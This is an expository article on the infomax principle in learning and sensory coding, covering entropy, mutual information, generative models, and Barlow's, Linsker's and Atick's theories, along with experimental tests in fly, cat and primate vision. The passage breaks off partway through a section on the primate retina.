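# The infomax principle in learning: mutual information between data, neural activity and model parameters

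## What does it mean for a learner to maximise information?

The infomax principle is that a sensory system or learning machine should use, of all the mappings from input to output available to it, the one whose output carries the most information about the input, given the system's noise and other limits. Ralph Linsker proposed it for artificial neural networks in 1988, and Horace Barlow had made a similar argument about sensory nerves in 1961. Researchers have since applied the idea to separating mixed signals, explaining data by hidden causes, and fitting a model's parameters, though the meaning of "information" has changed somewhat across these uses.

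### Entropy and mutual information

The technical sense of the word comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, published in 1948. Shannon wanted a measure of uncertainty that varied continuously with the probabilities, grew with the number of equally likely outcomes, and added up properly when one choice breaks into two successive ones. Up to a choice of unit, only one formula does all of this:

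$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

This is the entropy of Y. Logarithms to base 2 give it in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. For n possible outcomes, it has a maximum of log n when all are equally likely.

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

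$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

It is symmetric and never negative, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent.

Suppose a light is bright or dark with equal probability, and a neuron always fires when the light is bright but also fires half the time when it is dark. Before the neuron is observed, the light has an entropy of 1 bit. The neuron is silent a quarter of the time, and silence means the light is dark. A spike makes bright twice as likely as dark, which leaves an entropy of 0.918 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so the neuron's activity carries 0.311 bits about the light. Subtracting the 0.5 bits of noise from the neuron's own entropy of 0.811 bits gives the same result. Learning that the light is dark raises the uncertainty about the neuron to 1 bit, because the neuron is then equally likely to fire or stay silent,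 but the average uncertainty over both states of the light must still fall.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For the neuron, the divergence of the updated belief about the light from the original one is 1 bit after silence and 0.082 bits after a spike. The average of these, weighted by how often each response occurs, is again 0.311 bits, so mutual information is the average divergence of the updated belief from the original one. The order of the arguments matters. Swapping them after silence makes the divergence infinite, because the original belief gave probability one half to something the new belief rules out.

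If the neuron could stop its spontaneous firing, its output would carry the whole bit. Infomax is a search for improvements like this one, with the statistics of the light held fixed because sensory systems mostly can't choose their inputs. An engineer computing the capacity of a telephone line does the reverse, keeping the channel fixed and finding the input statistics that maximise the information it transmits.

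### Continuous variables and the infinite channel

Light levels, voltages and connection strengths are continuous. For these Shannon replaced the sum with an integral over a probability density:

$$H(Y) = -\int p(y)\log p(y)\,dy$$

Most authors now call this quantity differential entropy. It keeps many properties of the discrete version, but it is not an absolute measure of randomness, because its value depends on the units. A variable with a uniform distribution over an interval of length v has entropy log v. If the interval is half a metre long, the entropy is −1 bit when length is measured in metres and about +9 bits when it is measured in millimetres. A negative value means only that the variable is more concentrated than a uniform distribution over one unit of the chosen scale. A Gaussian variable has negative entropy when its standard deviation is below about 0.24 units.

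Mutual information does not have this problem because it is a difference of two entropies. As Shannon pointed out, a change of coordinates shifts both entropies by the same amount, so their difference does not change.

It has a different problem, which is that it can be infinite. Suppose the output is the input plus independent noise, both Gaussian, with variances S and N. Then

$$I(X;Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

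in bits. Equal variances give half a bit, a ratio of 15 gives 2 bits, and a ratio of a million gives about 10. There is no ceiling. An exact real number has endless digits, and a noiseless channel passes on all of them.

This also happens with variables that aren't Gaussian. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove that the mutual information between two variables is infinite whenever one is a deterministic function of the other and takes a continuous spread of values. For example, if y is a number between 0 and 1, the fractional parts of 2y and 100y both have infinite mutual information with y, even though the second discards the first two decimal digits of y. Dividing the variables into bins makes the mutual information finite and ranks the two functions sensibly. With 300 bins and uniformly distributed y, it is about 7.2 bits for the fractional part of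 2y and about 1.6 bits for that of 100y.

Adding a little noise also makes the answer finite, but it doesn't separate the two maps. For uniform noise of amplitude ε, Bian and Bollt get ln(1/ε) nats for every multiplier. When the noise enters after the mapping and is the same for every mapping, the term H(X|Y) is the same too, so only the output entropy H(X) can differ. Here it doesn't, because all of these maps produce a uniform output. An infomax learner can therefore still rank mappings as the noise vanishes, even though every total tends to infinity, but it ranks them only by output entropy and misses any difference that output entropy doesn't capture.

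### Generative models, and two kinds of averaging

The rest of the vocabulary comes from statistics, where the arrows point the other way. So far the input came first and the response followed. A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes produce data. Shimazaki (2019), in *The principles of adaptation in organisms and machines I*, writes it as

$$p(y,x,w) = p(y|x,w)\,p(x|w)\,p(w)$$

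Y is the data. X is a latent variable, an unobserved cause assumed in the model. W is the set of parameters, which describe the features of the situation that stay the same.

Suppose a lamp is on with probability w. A sensor always reads high when the lamp is on, and reads high half the time when it is off. The lamp's state is the latent variable, and w, the probability that it is on before any reading, is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed reading as a function of the lamp's state. For a high reading, it is 1 if the lamp is on and 1/2 if it is off. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales to give the posterior. If w is 1/2, a high reading raises the probability that the lamp is on from 1/2 to 2/3.

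In Shimazaki's interpretation of the brain, the posterior over X corresponds to stimulus-evoked activity, the prior to spontaneous activity, and W to brain structure. Under this interpretation, a neuron's response is an estimate of causes, although the physical signal still travels from the world into the brain.

To judge a value of w from the readings alone, one has to sum out the lamp:

$$p(Y|w) = \int p(Y|x,w)\,p(x|w)\,dx$$

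This is the marginal likelihood, which is (1+w)/2 for one high reading. Maximum likelihood learning picks the w that makes the observed data most probable. This is equivalent to minimising KL[data‖model], the divergence between the data's distribution and the model's.

The Bayesian evidence goes a step further and averages out the parameters as well. For a dataset D of n independent samples,

$$p(D) = \int p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(Y_i|w)\,dw$$

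Suppose two readings are both high. The marginal likelihood of the pair is (1+w)²/4, which reaches its maximum of 1 at w = 1. If every w between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand, averaging over w gives the evidence for the whole model, which is 7/12, or about 0.58. This is larger than 9/16, the product of the evidence for each reading taken alone, because the first high reading makes large values of w more plausible and so makes a second high reading more likely. Each sample has its own lamp state, but all the samples share one w, so the learner can learn about w from every sample.

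The names "marginal likelihood" and "evidence" are used inconsistently in the literature. Shimazaki lists both as names for p(Y|w). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), the paper in which Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder, also uses "marginal likelihood" for the quantity with only the latent variables integrated out. The physicist David MacKay used "evidence" for the parameter-averaged quantity in a 2003 textbook, but called the same quantity the marginal likelihood in a comment on the blog post *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011). The inconsistency is understandable because what counts as a parameter depends on one's point of view. As Shimazaki remarks, one could call x the parameter and w a hyperparameter. It is therefore safer to check which unknowns have been averaged out. Calling p(Y|w) the marginal likelihood and p(D) the Bayesian evidence keeps the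 two quantities distinct.

### Three quantities under one name

With these tools it is possible to say what an "infomax" learner might be maximising. There are at least three candidates.

In the classical sense, a learner maximises I(Y;X), the mutual information between its input X and its neural activity Y. This definition does not refer to hidden causes. *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1994) adjusts a network's weights and nonlinear response curves by gradient ascent on this quantity. The input distribution, the noise and the limits on the output stay fixed. Without some such limit, a network could increase its output entropy indefinitely by raising its gain. The fuller account of the method, *An information-maximization approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution* (1995), works in the zero-noise limit, where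 the mutual information is infinite and only the comparison of output entropies is meaningful.

**Data and latent code, also I(Y;X).** Here Y is the data and X is the latent variable of a generative model. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* notes that the latent variables can be read as a code for the data. Training adjusts the generative model and a recognition model q(x|y), which approximates the posterior, while the data distribution and usually the form of the prior over codes stay fixed. The mutual information depends on which joint distribution is used. One can pair real data with the codes that q assigns to them, or draw codes from the prior and generate data from them with the model. The two results can differ unless the model fits the data and q matches the true posterior.

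**Data and parameters, I(D;W).** Here the whole dataset is the channel's input and the learned parameters are its output. The learner can vary the rule that turns a dataset into parameters, but the distribution that the data come from stays fixed. A strict Bayesian can choose only the model and its prior, because Bayes' theorem fixes the rule. Mutual information can be infinite here too. A maximum likelihood estimate is a deterministic function of the data, so if it takes a continuous range of values, its mutual information with the data is infinite even without any attempt to maximise it.

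The disagreement is sharpest over the parameters. Shimazaki presents learning as communication between world and brain, aims to make the information between data and parameters large, and argues that maximum likelihood can be expected to do this. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, treats what looks like the same quantity as a penalty. When the posterior over a parameter has a single sharp peak, the evidence is roughly the best-fit likelihood times an "Occam factor", the fraction of the parameter's prior range that is still plausible after the data arrive. The logarithm of that factor measures the information gained about the parameter, so for a given quality of fit, each bit gained halves the evidence for the model. If the data narrow the range to a hundredth, for example, the gain is about 6.6 bits and the evidence is about a hundredth of the best-fit likelihood.

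Both positions are reasonable. A learner that ignores its data has zero information in its parameters and has learned nothing. A learner that copies a discrete dataset exactly into its parameters has H(D), the maximum possible, but may still be unable to predict the next sample. Language models that memorise their training text raise a similar concern. The conflict also extends to neural activity. Bell and Sejnowski increase the information between input and activity, while in Shimazaki's account a well-trained model reduces it, conditional on what the parameters already hold.

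Some of this conflict may arise because the two quantities measure different things. MacKay's gain is computed for one dataset and measures the change from a prior to a posterior that still has some width. Shimazaki's quantity is averaged over possible data and uses a single best estimate of the parameters, which has no width. Whether the conflict remains when both treat the data and parameters the same way depends on how I(D;W) changes as the likelihood increases.

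## Why did Barlow and Linsker propose that sensory systems maximise information?

Much of what reaches the senses is predictable. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, edges tend to continue in the same direction, and a view rarely changes much from one moment to the next. A nerve that transmits every point separately therefore uses much of its capacity to send information the brain could have worked out without it. The psychologist Fred Attneave and the physiologist Horace Barlow developed this argument in the 1950s, soon after Shannon published his theory. Ralph Linsker, a researcher at IBM, arrived at a related principle three decades later by asking what a simple learning rule achieves.

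### Predictable pictures

Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, used a guessing game to show how predictable a picture can be. The picture showed a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk, against a white wall, and was divided into 4,000 cells. People guessed the colour of each cell, row by row, and kept guessing until they were right. Random guessing among the three colours would produce about 4,000 errors, but six people made between 13 and 26. From scores like these, Attneave estimated that the picture contained between 34 and 156 bits, out of a possible 6,340, which makes it at least 97.5% redundant.

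The errors clustered where the colour changed, especially at corners. In another experiment, 80 people represented outline shapes with ten dots each and put most of the dots where the outline bent sharply. Attneave also drew a recognisable sleeping cat by joining 38 such points with straight lines. *Information along contours and object boundaries* later derived an exact formula for information as a function of curvature. In a closed outline, the concave stretches carry more information than the convex ones.

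Attneave concluded that a major job of perception is to describe the input more economically, and compared this to an engineer's task of sending pictures down an almost noise-free channel. But an engineer knows that someone will look at the picture, and can ask which details that person would miss. Linsker (1990) points out in *Perceptual Neural Organization* that the brain has no obvious reason to reconstruct the original scene, so it is unclear what should decide which details to drop.

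### Barlow's economy of impulses

Barlow started with the retina. Its anatomy was complicated, its behaviour changed with the light level, and physiologists were collecting facts about it without knowing what it was for. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) offered three hypotheses about sensory relays, the places where one set of neurons passes signals to the next. A relay might detect "passwords", the few stimuli that trigger a particular behaviour, such as the small moving object that makes a frog snap, and discard most of its other input. It might be a filter that other parts of the brain adjust to their needs. Or it might recode its input to reduce redundancy while losing little information, and in principle none. Barlow thought a relay might do all three, but most of the paper is about recoding.

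The argument relies on some deliberate simplifications. In each short interval a nerve fibre either carries an impulse or doesn't, and there is no noise. The number of fibres stays the same, and only their average firing rate can vary. Redundancy is then the unused fraction of the channel:

$$R = 1 - \frac{H}{C}$$

Here H is the entropy of the messages and C is the most information the fibres could carry at their average firing rate. A code that gives every input its own output leaves H unchanged, so it can reduce redundancy only by lowering C. For fibres that are silent more than half the time, lowering C means using fewer impulses. The best code therefore gives the fewest impulses to the most common inputs.

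Barlow illustrated this with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. Both inputs are silent in 80% of intervals, both fire in 13%, A fires alone in 6%, and B fires alone in 1%. The economical code leaves both outputs silent when both inputs are silent, and makes both fire only for the rarest pattern, B alone. Each of the other two patterns produces one impulse, on a different output. The average number of impulses falls from 0.33 to 0.21 per interval. The outputs still carry the full 0.95 bits, and redundancy drops from about 26% to 2%.

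One output fibre of this small code fires exactly when A and B differ, so studying either input alone would not reveal what it responds to. Barlow predicted that real neurons might likewise respond to rather complex features. He also predicted that responses to familiar stimuli should be weak, and that the code should change when the statistics of the stimuli change.

The code was also attractive for reasons other than economy. To assign few impulses to common inputs and more to rare ones, a relay has to reflect which inputs are common and which are rare, so the code is a crude model of the environment. Because unusual events produce more impulses, an animal would also find them easier to notice and to connect with a reward or a danger.

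### The best response curve for one neuron

Infomax maximises the information sent through a channel of fixed capacity, whereas Barlow reduced the capacity while keeping the information fixed. Both reduce the fraction of capacity that goes unused. For a single neuron without appreciable noise, the infomax problem has an exact solution, which Atick (1992) derives in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, following an analysis that Simon Laughlin published in 1981.

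Suppose the neuron turns a light level y into a response x = g(y), where g always increases and the response runs from 0 to a maximum, x_max. If a small amount of noise affects every response level equally, the neuron transmits the most information when its output entropy H(X) is highest. To find the highest possible value, compare the distribution of responses with a uniform distribution u over the same range:

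$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,u] = \log x_{\max} - H(X) \geq 0$$

H(X) therefore can't exceed log x_max, and it reaches that limit only when every response is equally common. An increasing response curve moves probability around without creating or destroying any, so p(x) dx = p(y) dy. Setting p(x) to the constant 1/x_max gives

$$g'(y) = x_{\max}\,p(y), \qquad g(y) = x_{\max}\int_{-\infty}^{y} p(y')\,dy'$$

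The integral is the cumulative distribution of the input, so the neuron's response to a light level should be proportional to the fraction of inputs below that level. The response curve is steepest where inputs are most common. Image-processing software uses the same method, called histogram equalisation, to bring out detail in low-contrast photographs.

For example, suppose a neuron has four distinguishable responses and its input follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. If the neuron changes its response at 1, 2 and 3, it gives the lowest response 63% of the time and conveys 1.43 bits. If it changes at 0.29, 0.69 and 1.39, it gives each response a quarter of the time and conveys the full 2 bits. Laughlin found that the responses of a neuron in the blowfly's eye closely matched the predicted curve.

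The solution holds only if the noise is equal at all response levels. It also doesn't account for how important each light level is. A light level that occurs once a year gets almost no share of the response range, even if it means that a predator is near.

With several neurons, equalising each one separately isn't enough, because they might all carry the same signal. Atick suggests recoding the inputs into independent signals first and equalising those. This method still leaves out noise, which was central to Linsker's version.

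### Linsker's principle

Linsker had been simulating layers of model neurons with a Hebbian learning rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Although the rule contained no terms for contrast or edges, neurons in earlier layers came to respond to contrast and those in later layers to the orientation of edges, much as neurons in the early visual system do.

Further analysis gave a possible explanation. With a suitable limit on the weights, a Hebbian rule maximises the variance of a cell's output. This is close to principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. Of all linear cells, such a cell's output also allows the most accurate estimate of its inputs and, under some conditions, conveys the most information about them.

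Linsker (1987), in *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*, extended this from one cell to a whole layer by applying the infomax principle to the connections between one layer and the next. These connections maximise information within limits that include how far lateral connections reach and how much each cell can compute. The theory assumes that input statistics stay constant and that later layers send no feedback. It applies to each stage of processing in turn, in the retina or beyond it.

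The principle takes noise into account, so it gives a rule for which details to drop, which Attneave's comparison did not. A layer can merge two inputs without losing information if noise would have made them indistinguishable anyway. The principle has no equivalent of Barlow's passwords, and Linsker acknowledged that the distinctions it preserves may not be the ones an animal needs. He suggested that other measures of similarity could sometimes be more useful.

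The quantity to maximise takes a simple form for linear cells. Linsker (1988), in *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, considered Gaussian inputs Y with covariance matrix Q, which lists the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. The outputs are X = WY plus noise, where W contains the connection weights and each output has independent Gaussian noise of variance s. The entropy of k Gaussian variables with covariance matrix Σ is

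$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left[(2\pi e)^k \det\Sigma\right]$$

The determinant grows with the volume over which the variables spread, so it shrinks when they are correlated. The outputs have covariance WQWᵀ + s**1**, where **1** is the identity matrix. Once the input is known, only the noise remains uncertain, and its covariance is s**1**. Subtracting the two entropies gives

$$I(Y;X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(\mathbf{1} + \frac{WQW^{T}}{s}\right)$$

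For one input and one output of unit weight, this is the earlier formula ½ log(1 + S/N).

With noise added at the output, larger weights would always give more information, so Linsker required the squared weights on each output to add up to 1. He called this constraint quite arbitrary, but showed that the same solutions follow without it if the noise enters on each input line, because larger weights then amplify signal and noise alike.

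### Redundancy and diversity

Suppose there are two independent inputs, with variances 4 and 1, and two outputs, each with a single connection of weight 1. If both outputs connect to the stronger input, the determinant is

$$\left(1+\frac{4}{s}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{4}{s}\right)^2 = 1 + \frac{8}{s}$$

If each output connects to a different input, it is

$$\left(1+\frac{4}{s}\right)\left(1+\frac{1}{s}\right) = 1 + \frac{5}{s} + \frac{4}{s^2}$$

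The second is larger when 4/s² is greater than 3/s, that is, when s is below 4/3. With little noise, a second copy of the strong input adds almost no information, so it is better for the second output to carry the weak input. With a lot of noise, the copy adds more information than the weak input would, because averaging two noisy readings halves the noise. Linsker called this a trade-off between redundancy and diversity.

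Besides these two wirings, cells can also mix their inputs, and the best mixture follows from a rule that information theorists call water-filling. The rule treats each independent component of the input as a section of a vessel, with its floor at a height equal to the noise variance divided by the component's variance. The total squared weight is poured in like water, and the depth over each section is the squared weight that component should get. Components with more variance have lower floors, so they get more weight.

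In the example, the two inputs share two units of squared weight. The strong input should get 1 + 3s/8 and the weak one 1 − 3s/8, until s reaches 8/3 and the weak input gets nothing. One way to do this is for both outputs to use the strong input, with one adding some of the weak input and the other subtracting the same amount. When s is 4/3, the weights are 0.87 on the strong input and plus or minus 0.5 on the weak one.

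| Noise variance s | Both outputs on the stronger input | One output on each input | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.17 bits | 4.41 bits | 4.41 bits |
| 4/3 | 1.40 bits | 1.40 bits | 1.46 bits |
| 4 | 0.79 bits | 0.66 bits | 0.79 bits |

The true optimum therefore lies between the two simple wirings for all s from 0 to 8/3, and moves gradually from one towards the other. At low noise, the gain from mixing is too small to show in the table.

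By the same reasoning, infomax amounts to redundancy reduction when each output has a fixed variance and there is very little noise, at least for Gaussian signals. The information then depends on the determinant of the output covariance. This determinant is largest when the outputs are uncorrelated, so maximising information means removing correlations. For two outputs with unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, the determinant is 0.19 rather than 1, which reduces the information by about 1.2 bits.

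When the noise is very large, the information in nats is roughly the total signal variance of the outputs divided by 2s. Correlations between outputs don't affect this approximation, so repeating a signal across outputs loses almost no information. If the layer's weights are limited, it transmits the most information when every output carries the strongest component. Infomax then adds redundancy that a strict redundancy reducer would remove.

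This trade-off depends on the constraint. If the cells in the example could rescale their signals to unit variance instead of having fixed weights, the two determinants would be 1 + 2/s and (1 + 1/s)². Separate outputs would then be better at every noise level, because the cells could amplify the weak input without penalty. Noise in the inputs can restore the trade-off, since amplifying a weak signal also amplifies its noise.

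### How centre-surround filters arise

Many cells in the retina have centre-surround receptive fields. Light in a small central region excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the other way round. Infomax offers a reason for this arrangement.

If two neighbouring receptors have signals with unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, the sum of the signals has 19 times the variance of their difference. To produce uncorrelated outputs of equal variance, a filter has to amplify the difference about 4.4 times as much as the sum. If the filter also treats the two receptors symmetrically, each output is 1.94 times its own receptor's signal minus 1.22 times its neighbour's. This is a small version of a centre-surround receptive field, in which the subtraction removes much of what the neighbours have in common and leaves more of the output range for contrast.

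If the receptors are instead so noisy that the difference between them is mostly noise, amplifying the difference would be pointless. If the filter passes only the sum, each output gives both receptors the same positive weight, so there is no inhibitory surround.

Linsker worked out the same effect for a ring of cells with correlations between nearby inputs. The first attempt produced no definite receptive fields. In a linear network, information depends on how strongly each spatial frequency (each fineness of light and dark stripes) gets through, but not on how the frequencies line up. Filters that spread across the whole ring can therefore carry as much information as compact ones. So Linsker made long connections noisier than short ones, reasoning that the branches of real neurons tend to be local.

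With that change, the best filter had an excitatory peak with shallow inhibitory flanks. Its negative, with an inhibitory centre, was equally good. Limiting the variance of the output and adding noise after that limit made the flanks deeper. Raising the noise on the connections made the centre broader, the flanks shallower and the overlap between neighbouring fields greater, which is again the shift from diversity to redundancy. A similar calculation for signals over time gave a cell excited by recent input and inhibited by somewhat older input.

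To predict the shape, the calculation therefore needed a preference for short connections as well as correlated inputs and noise. Linsker (1992), in *Deriving Receptive Fields Using An Optimal Encoding Criterion*, found another way to determine the shape. He made the cells slightly nonlinear, which favoured compact filters when the inputs contained localised features.

Joseph Atick and A. N. Redlich developed a more detailed theory of the retina, starting from redundancy reduction. They used David Field's finding that the power in natural images falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency. A filter can remove pairwise correlations by making the output power equal at all frequencies, which engineers call whitening. To do this, its gain must rise in proportion to f.

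Whitening at every frequency would fill the output with amplified noise, because the random arrival of photons adds noise with about the same power at all frequencies, while the image has little power at high ones. In Atick's version, a first stage suppresses frequencies where noise dominates and a second stage whitens what is left. The combined gain rises with frequency, reaches a peak and then falls. The corresponding spatial filter has a centre-surround shape.

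The theory also predicts how the filter should change with the light level. As the light dims, noise grows relative to the image, so the peak moves to lower spatial frequencies and eventually disappears, leaving a filter that averages over an area. Contrast sensitivity should be independent of the light level at low spatial frequencies and grow with its square root at high ones. Atick compared these predictions with measurements of human contrast sensitivity and found reasonable agreement over a wide range of light levels.

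He called the result a parameter-free prediction, but several of the theory's constants had to be chosen. Because none of them change with the light level, the agreement on how the curves shift is better evidence than the agreement on any single curve.

The same method extends to colour. Red-sensitive and green-sensitive cones respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths, so their signals are correlated, which makes their sum strong and their difference weak. The theory therefore predicts that the sum carries fine spatial detail and that the difference, which carries colour, is blurrier.

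Atick and Redlich set out to reduce redundancy while limiting the loss of information, but Linsker noted that their formula for the filter's gain was the same as infomax's except for the constraint. The two approaches became nearly the same once both included noise.

### Barlow's second thoughts

Meanwhile, Barlow was moving away from the idea of compression. In *Unsupervised Learning* (1989), he argued that redundancy supplies the knowledge in the brain's models of what usually happens. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he went further, concluding that the original hypothesis was right that redundancy is important but wrong about what the brain does with it.

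One reason was that the two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons. Recoding can't create information, so if capacity increases, redundancy must increase too. The 1961 paper had suggested that cortical neurons might fire so rarely that their total capacity stayed small. But later recordings from unanaesthetised animals found higher firing rates, and there was no convincing evidence of a large number of nearly silent cells.

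Barlow doubted that even the optic nerve was as much of a bottleneck as the cell counts suggest. There are far more receptors in the retina than fibres in the optic nerve, but receptors are much slower than nerve fibres, and in moderate or bright light only a small proportion of receptors are within their working range.

The other reason was that a compressed code is hard to learn from. Ten neurons that are each on or off can distinguish about 1,000 situations. In such a code each neuron is active in about half of the situations, so no neuron's firing rate shows how often any one of them occurs. An animal needs to know that frequency to judge whether, say, a sound predicts food or merely happens often. Barlow and Tony Gardner-Medwin calculated that, in a simple model, reliably counting 1,000 situations would need about 1,000 neurons, a hundred times as many as telling them apart.

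Barlow therefore recommended making redundancy visible instead of removing it. Ideally, neurons would fire rarely and independently of one another. Their unequal firing rates would show how common different events are, and multiplying the rates would give the expected frequency of any combination. Like the earlier proposal, this code uses few impulses, which also saves energy, but it no longer tries to use few neurons. Knowing the regularities would help an animal pick out faint signals, predict what comes next and learn.

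The argument from cell numbers is weaker against infomax than against compression, because Linsker's principle doesn't call for fewer neurons, and extra ones can increase the information by averaging out noise. The argument about learning is more serious. Any reversible recoding of a layer's activity leaves its mutual information with the input unchanged, so a compressed code and one that is easy to count from can carry exactly the same information. In that case, only the constraints can favour one code over the other.

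Barlow based the choice on what the animal has to do next. To act well, the animal must judge which hypotheses about its surroundings are likely to be true, and he proposed treating neural activity as an approximate estimate of those probabilities. Computing the probabilities with Bayes' theorem requires a generative model. Apart from what it inherits, an animal can build that model only from regularities in its sensory signals.

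## How well does information maximisation predict real neurons?

Efficient coding predicts how a cell should respond, given the statistics of natural scenes and the cell's noise and limits. Physiologists can check these predictions with an electrode. Most tests come from the first few stages of vision, where experimenters can control the input precisely and only a few steps separate a cell from the light.

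### Response curves in the fly

The large monopolar cells behind the blowfly's photoreceptors respond to contrast with a graded voltage. Histogram equalisation predicts that this response should follow the cumulative distribution of contrasts in the fly's surroundings. Laughlin (1981), in *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity*, measured both curves and compared them.

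*Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (2023) describes Laughlin's procedure. Laughlin photographed woodland and lakeside vegetation and scanned the scenes horizontally, as the eye of a turning fly would, with a blur that matched the resolution of a fly's photoreceptor. Laughlin calculated the contrast at each point by subtracting the average intensity of the surrounding stretch of the scan from the point's intensity, then dividing by that average. Laughlin then recorded how the cells responded when a light stepped above or below a steady background. The average responses lay close to the predicted curve, which had no adjustable slope or midpoint. According to *Bayesian efficient coding* (2026), many regard this as the first experimental validation of Barlow's theory.

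The prediction did depend on the length of the stretches Laughlin used, which were 10, 25 or 50 degrees. A longer stretch usually includes more variation, which widens the distribution of contrasts and makes the predicted curve shallower.

The match also leaves some doubt about what the curve is good for. Suppose the goal were to estimate the contrast y with the least squared error, instead of transmitting the most information. With a little noise, equal at all response levels, the error at y is proportional to 1/g′(y), where g is the response curve. The best curve then minimises

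$$\int \frac{p(y)}{g'(y)^2}\,dy$$

for a given response range. The solution makes the slope proportional to the cube root of p(y), whereas infomax makes it proportional to p(y) itself. For a Gaussian distribution of contrasts, the least-error curve is about 1.7 times as wide as the infomax curve. The two goals therefore make different predictions, but telling them apart requires a good measurement of how widely natural contrasts vary.

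A stronger test is to change the input statistics and see whether the neuron's response curve adapts, since a lucky choice of constants could more easily explain a single good fit. Experimenters did this with H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly that *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) also examines. When they widened the range of velocities in the stimulus, the neuron's response curve stretched by close to the amount that would transmit the most information for each range.

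### Decorrelation in the cat thalamus

Light levels in natural scenes tend to change slowly. For coarse spatial patterns, their power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is temporal frequency. The theory therefore predicts whitening in time as well as in space, which would give a relay's output a flat spectrum.

Dan, Atick and Reid (1996), in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, looked for this flat spectrum in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex. They showed films, including *Casablanca*, to anaesthetised cats and recorded from 51 X-cells, which respond roughly linearly to light. Between 3 and 15 Hz, response power deviated from flatness by only about 11% on average.

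A cell that fired at random would also have a flat spectrum, so the experiment needed a control. When the screen flickered with white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, the spectra of 75 cells rose with frequency, deviating from flatness by about 51% on average. The cells were therefore amplifying fast changes, which flattens the spectrum of natural input. A linear filter for each cell, with negative firing rates set to zero, predicted the responses to short films almost as well as the responses to one set of repeats predicted those to another.

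The result concerns correlations over time in one class of cell, and does not show whether neighbouring cells repeat each other's signals. The spectrum was also far from flat outside the range of 3 to 15 Hz. Dan and colleagues attributed the failure at low frequencies to the cells' short responses, which typically last less than 200 milliseconds. They suggested that whitening at high frequencies would mostly amplify noise. Both explanations are plausible, but the theory did not predict the two limits.

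### Surrounds and thresholds in the retina

Early support for the theory of centre-surround filters came largely from human contrast sensitivity, which depends on the whole visual system. Recordings from retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, allow a more direct test.

In 2012, experimenters showed isolated salamander retinas a flickering pattern with long-range correlations like those of natural scenes. As the theory predicts, the ganglion cells were much less correlated with one another than the corresponding points of the pattern were. For cells 300 micrometres apart, the retina removed 92% of the correlation that the receptive-field centres alone would have left. But the surrounds accounted for only about 25% of this reduction, while noise accounted for 15% and nonlinear processing, including a high firing threshold, for 60%.

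In bright, high-contrast conditions, the theory predicts that the surround will fully cancel the centre under uniform light, but in macaque ganglion cells the surround is only about half as strong as the centre. *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* (2018) predicts, from models fitted to retinal recordings, that most of the decorrelation happens one step earlier, at a threshold in the synapses of bipolar cells, which carry signals from the photoreceptors towards the ganglion cells. The surrounds were too weak to have the same effect. A threshold decorrelates because two cells with similar inputs may rise and fall together without reaching their highest peaks at the same moments, so if each cell fires only at its peaks, the spikes seldom coincide.

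Sparse firing also turns out to be an efficient use of spikes. Suppose a ganglion cell can change its firing rate every 50 milliseconds, averages 1.1 spikes per second, and produces spikes at random around whatever rate it has set. If it is always either silent or firing at one fixed rate, the information depends strongly on how often it is active:

| Share of time active | Rate when active | Information per 50 ms |
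|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 spikes per second | 0.05 bits |
| 5.5% | 20 spikes per second | 0.17 bits |
| 1% | 110 spikes per second | 0.08 bits |

In the first case, about 90% of the active periods contain no spike, so they look just like silence. In the last case, the signal is easy to tell from silence, but the cell almost never uses it. The middle row is the optimum that the salamander experimenters calculated for a typical cell. They compared many response curves, both smooth and steep, and found that a step was best. Laughlin's smooth curve is best for a voltage with equal noise at every level, but the noise in a spike count grows with the firing rate.

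Real cells were less abrupt than this ideal, but they came fairly close. The median salamander cell transmitted 73% of the most information possible at its average firing rate. For macaque cells, the corresponding estimate from published recordings was 81%.

These results show that decorrelation and redundancy reduction are different, though the early theory treated them almost as one idea. In the same model, a higher threshold makes the cells less correlated but more redundant. Correlation measures redundancy properly only for Gaussian signals, and spike trains are far from Gaussian, so finding decorrelation doesn't establish that the coding is efficient.

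### How close the primate retina comes to the optimum

Each cell in the salamander study could be efficient even if the population wasted capacity by repeating the same information. *Efficient Coding of Spatial Information in the Primate Retina* (Doi, Gauthier and colleagues, 2012) examined whole populations. In three pieces of macaque retina, the researchers measured how strongly every cone (the photoreceptor for daylight) drove every ganglion cell of the four most common types. The largest piece contained 706 cones and 131 ganglion cells.

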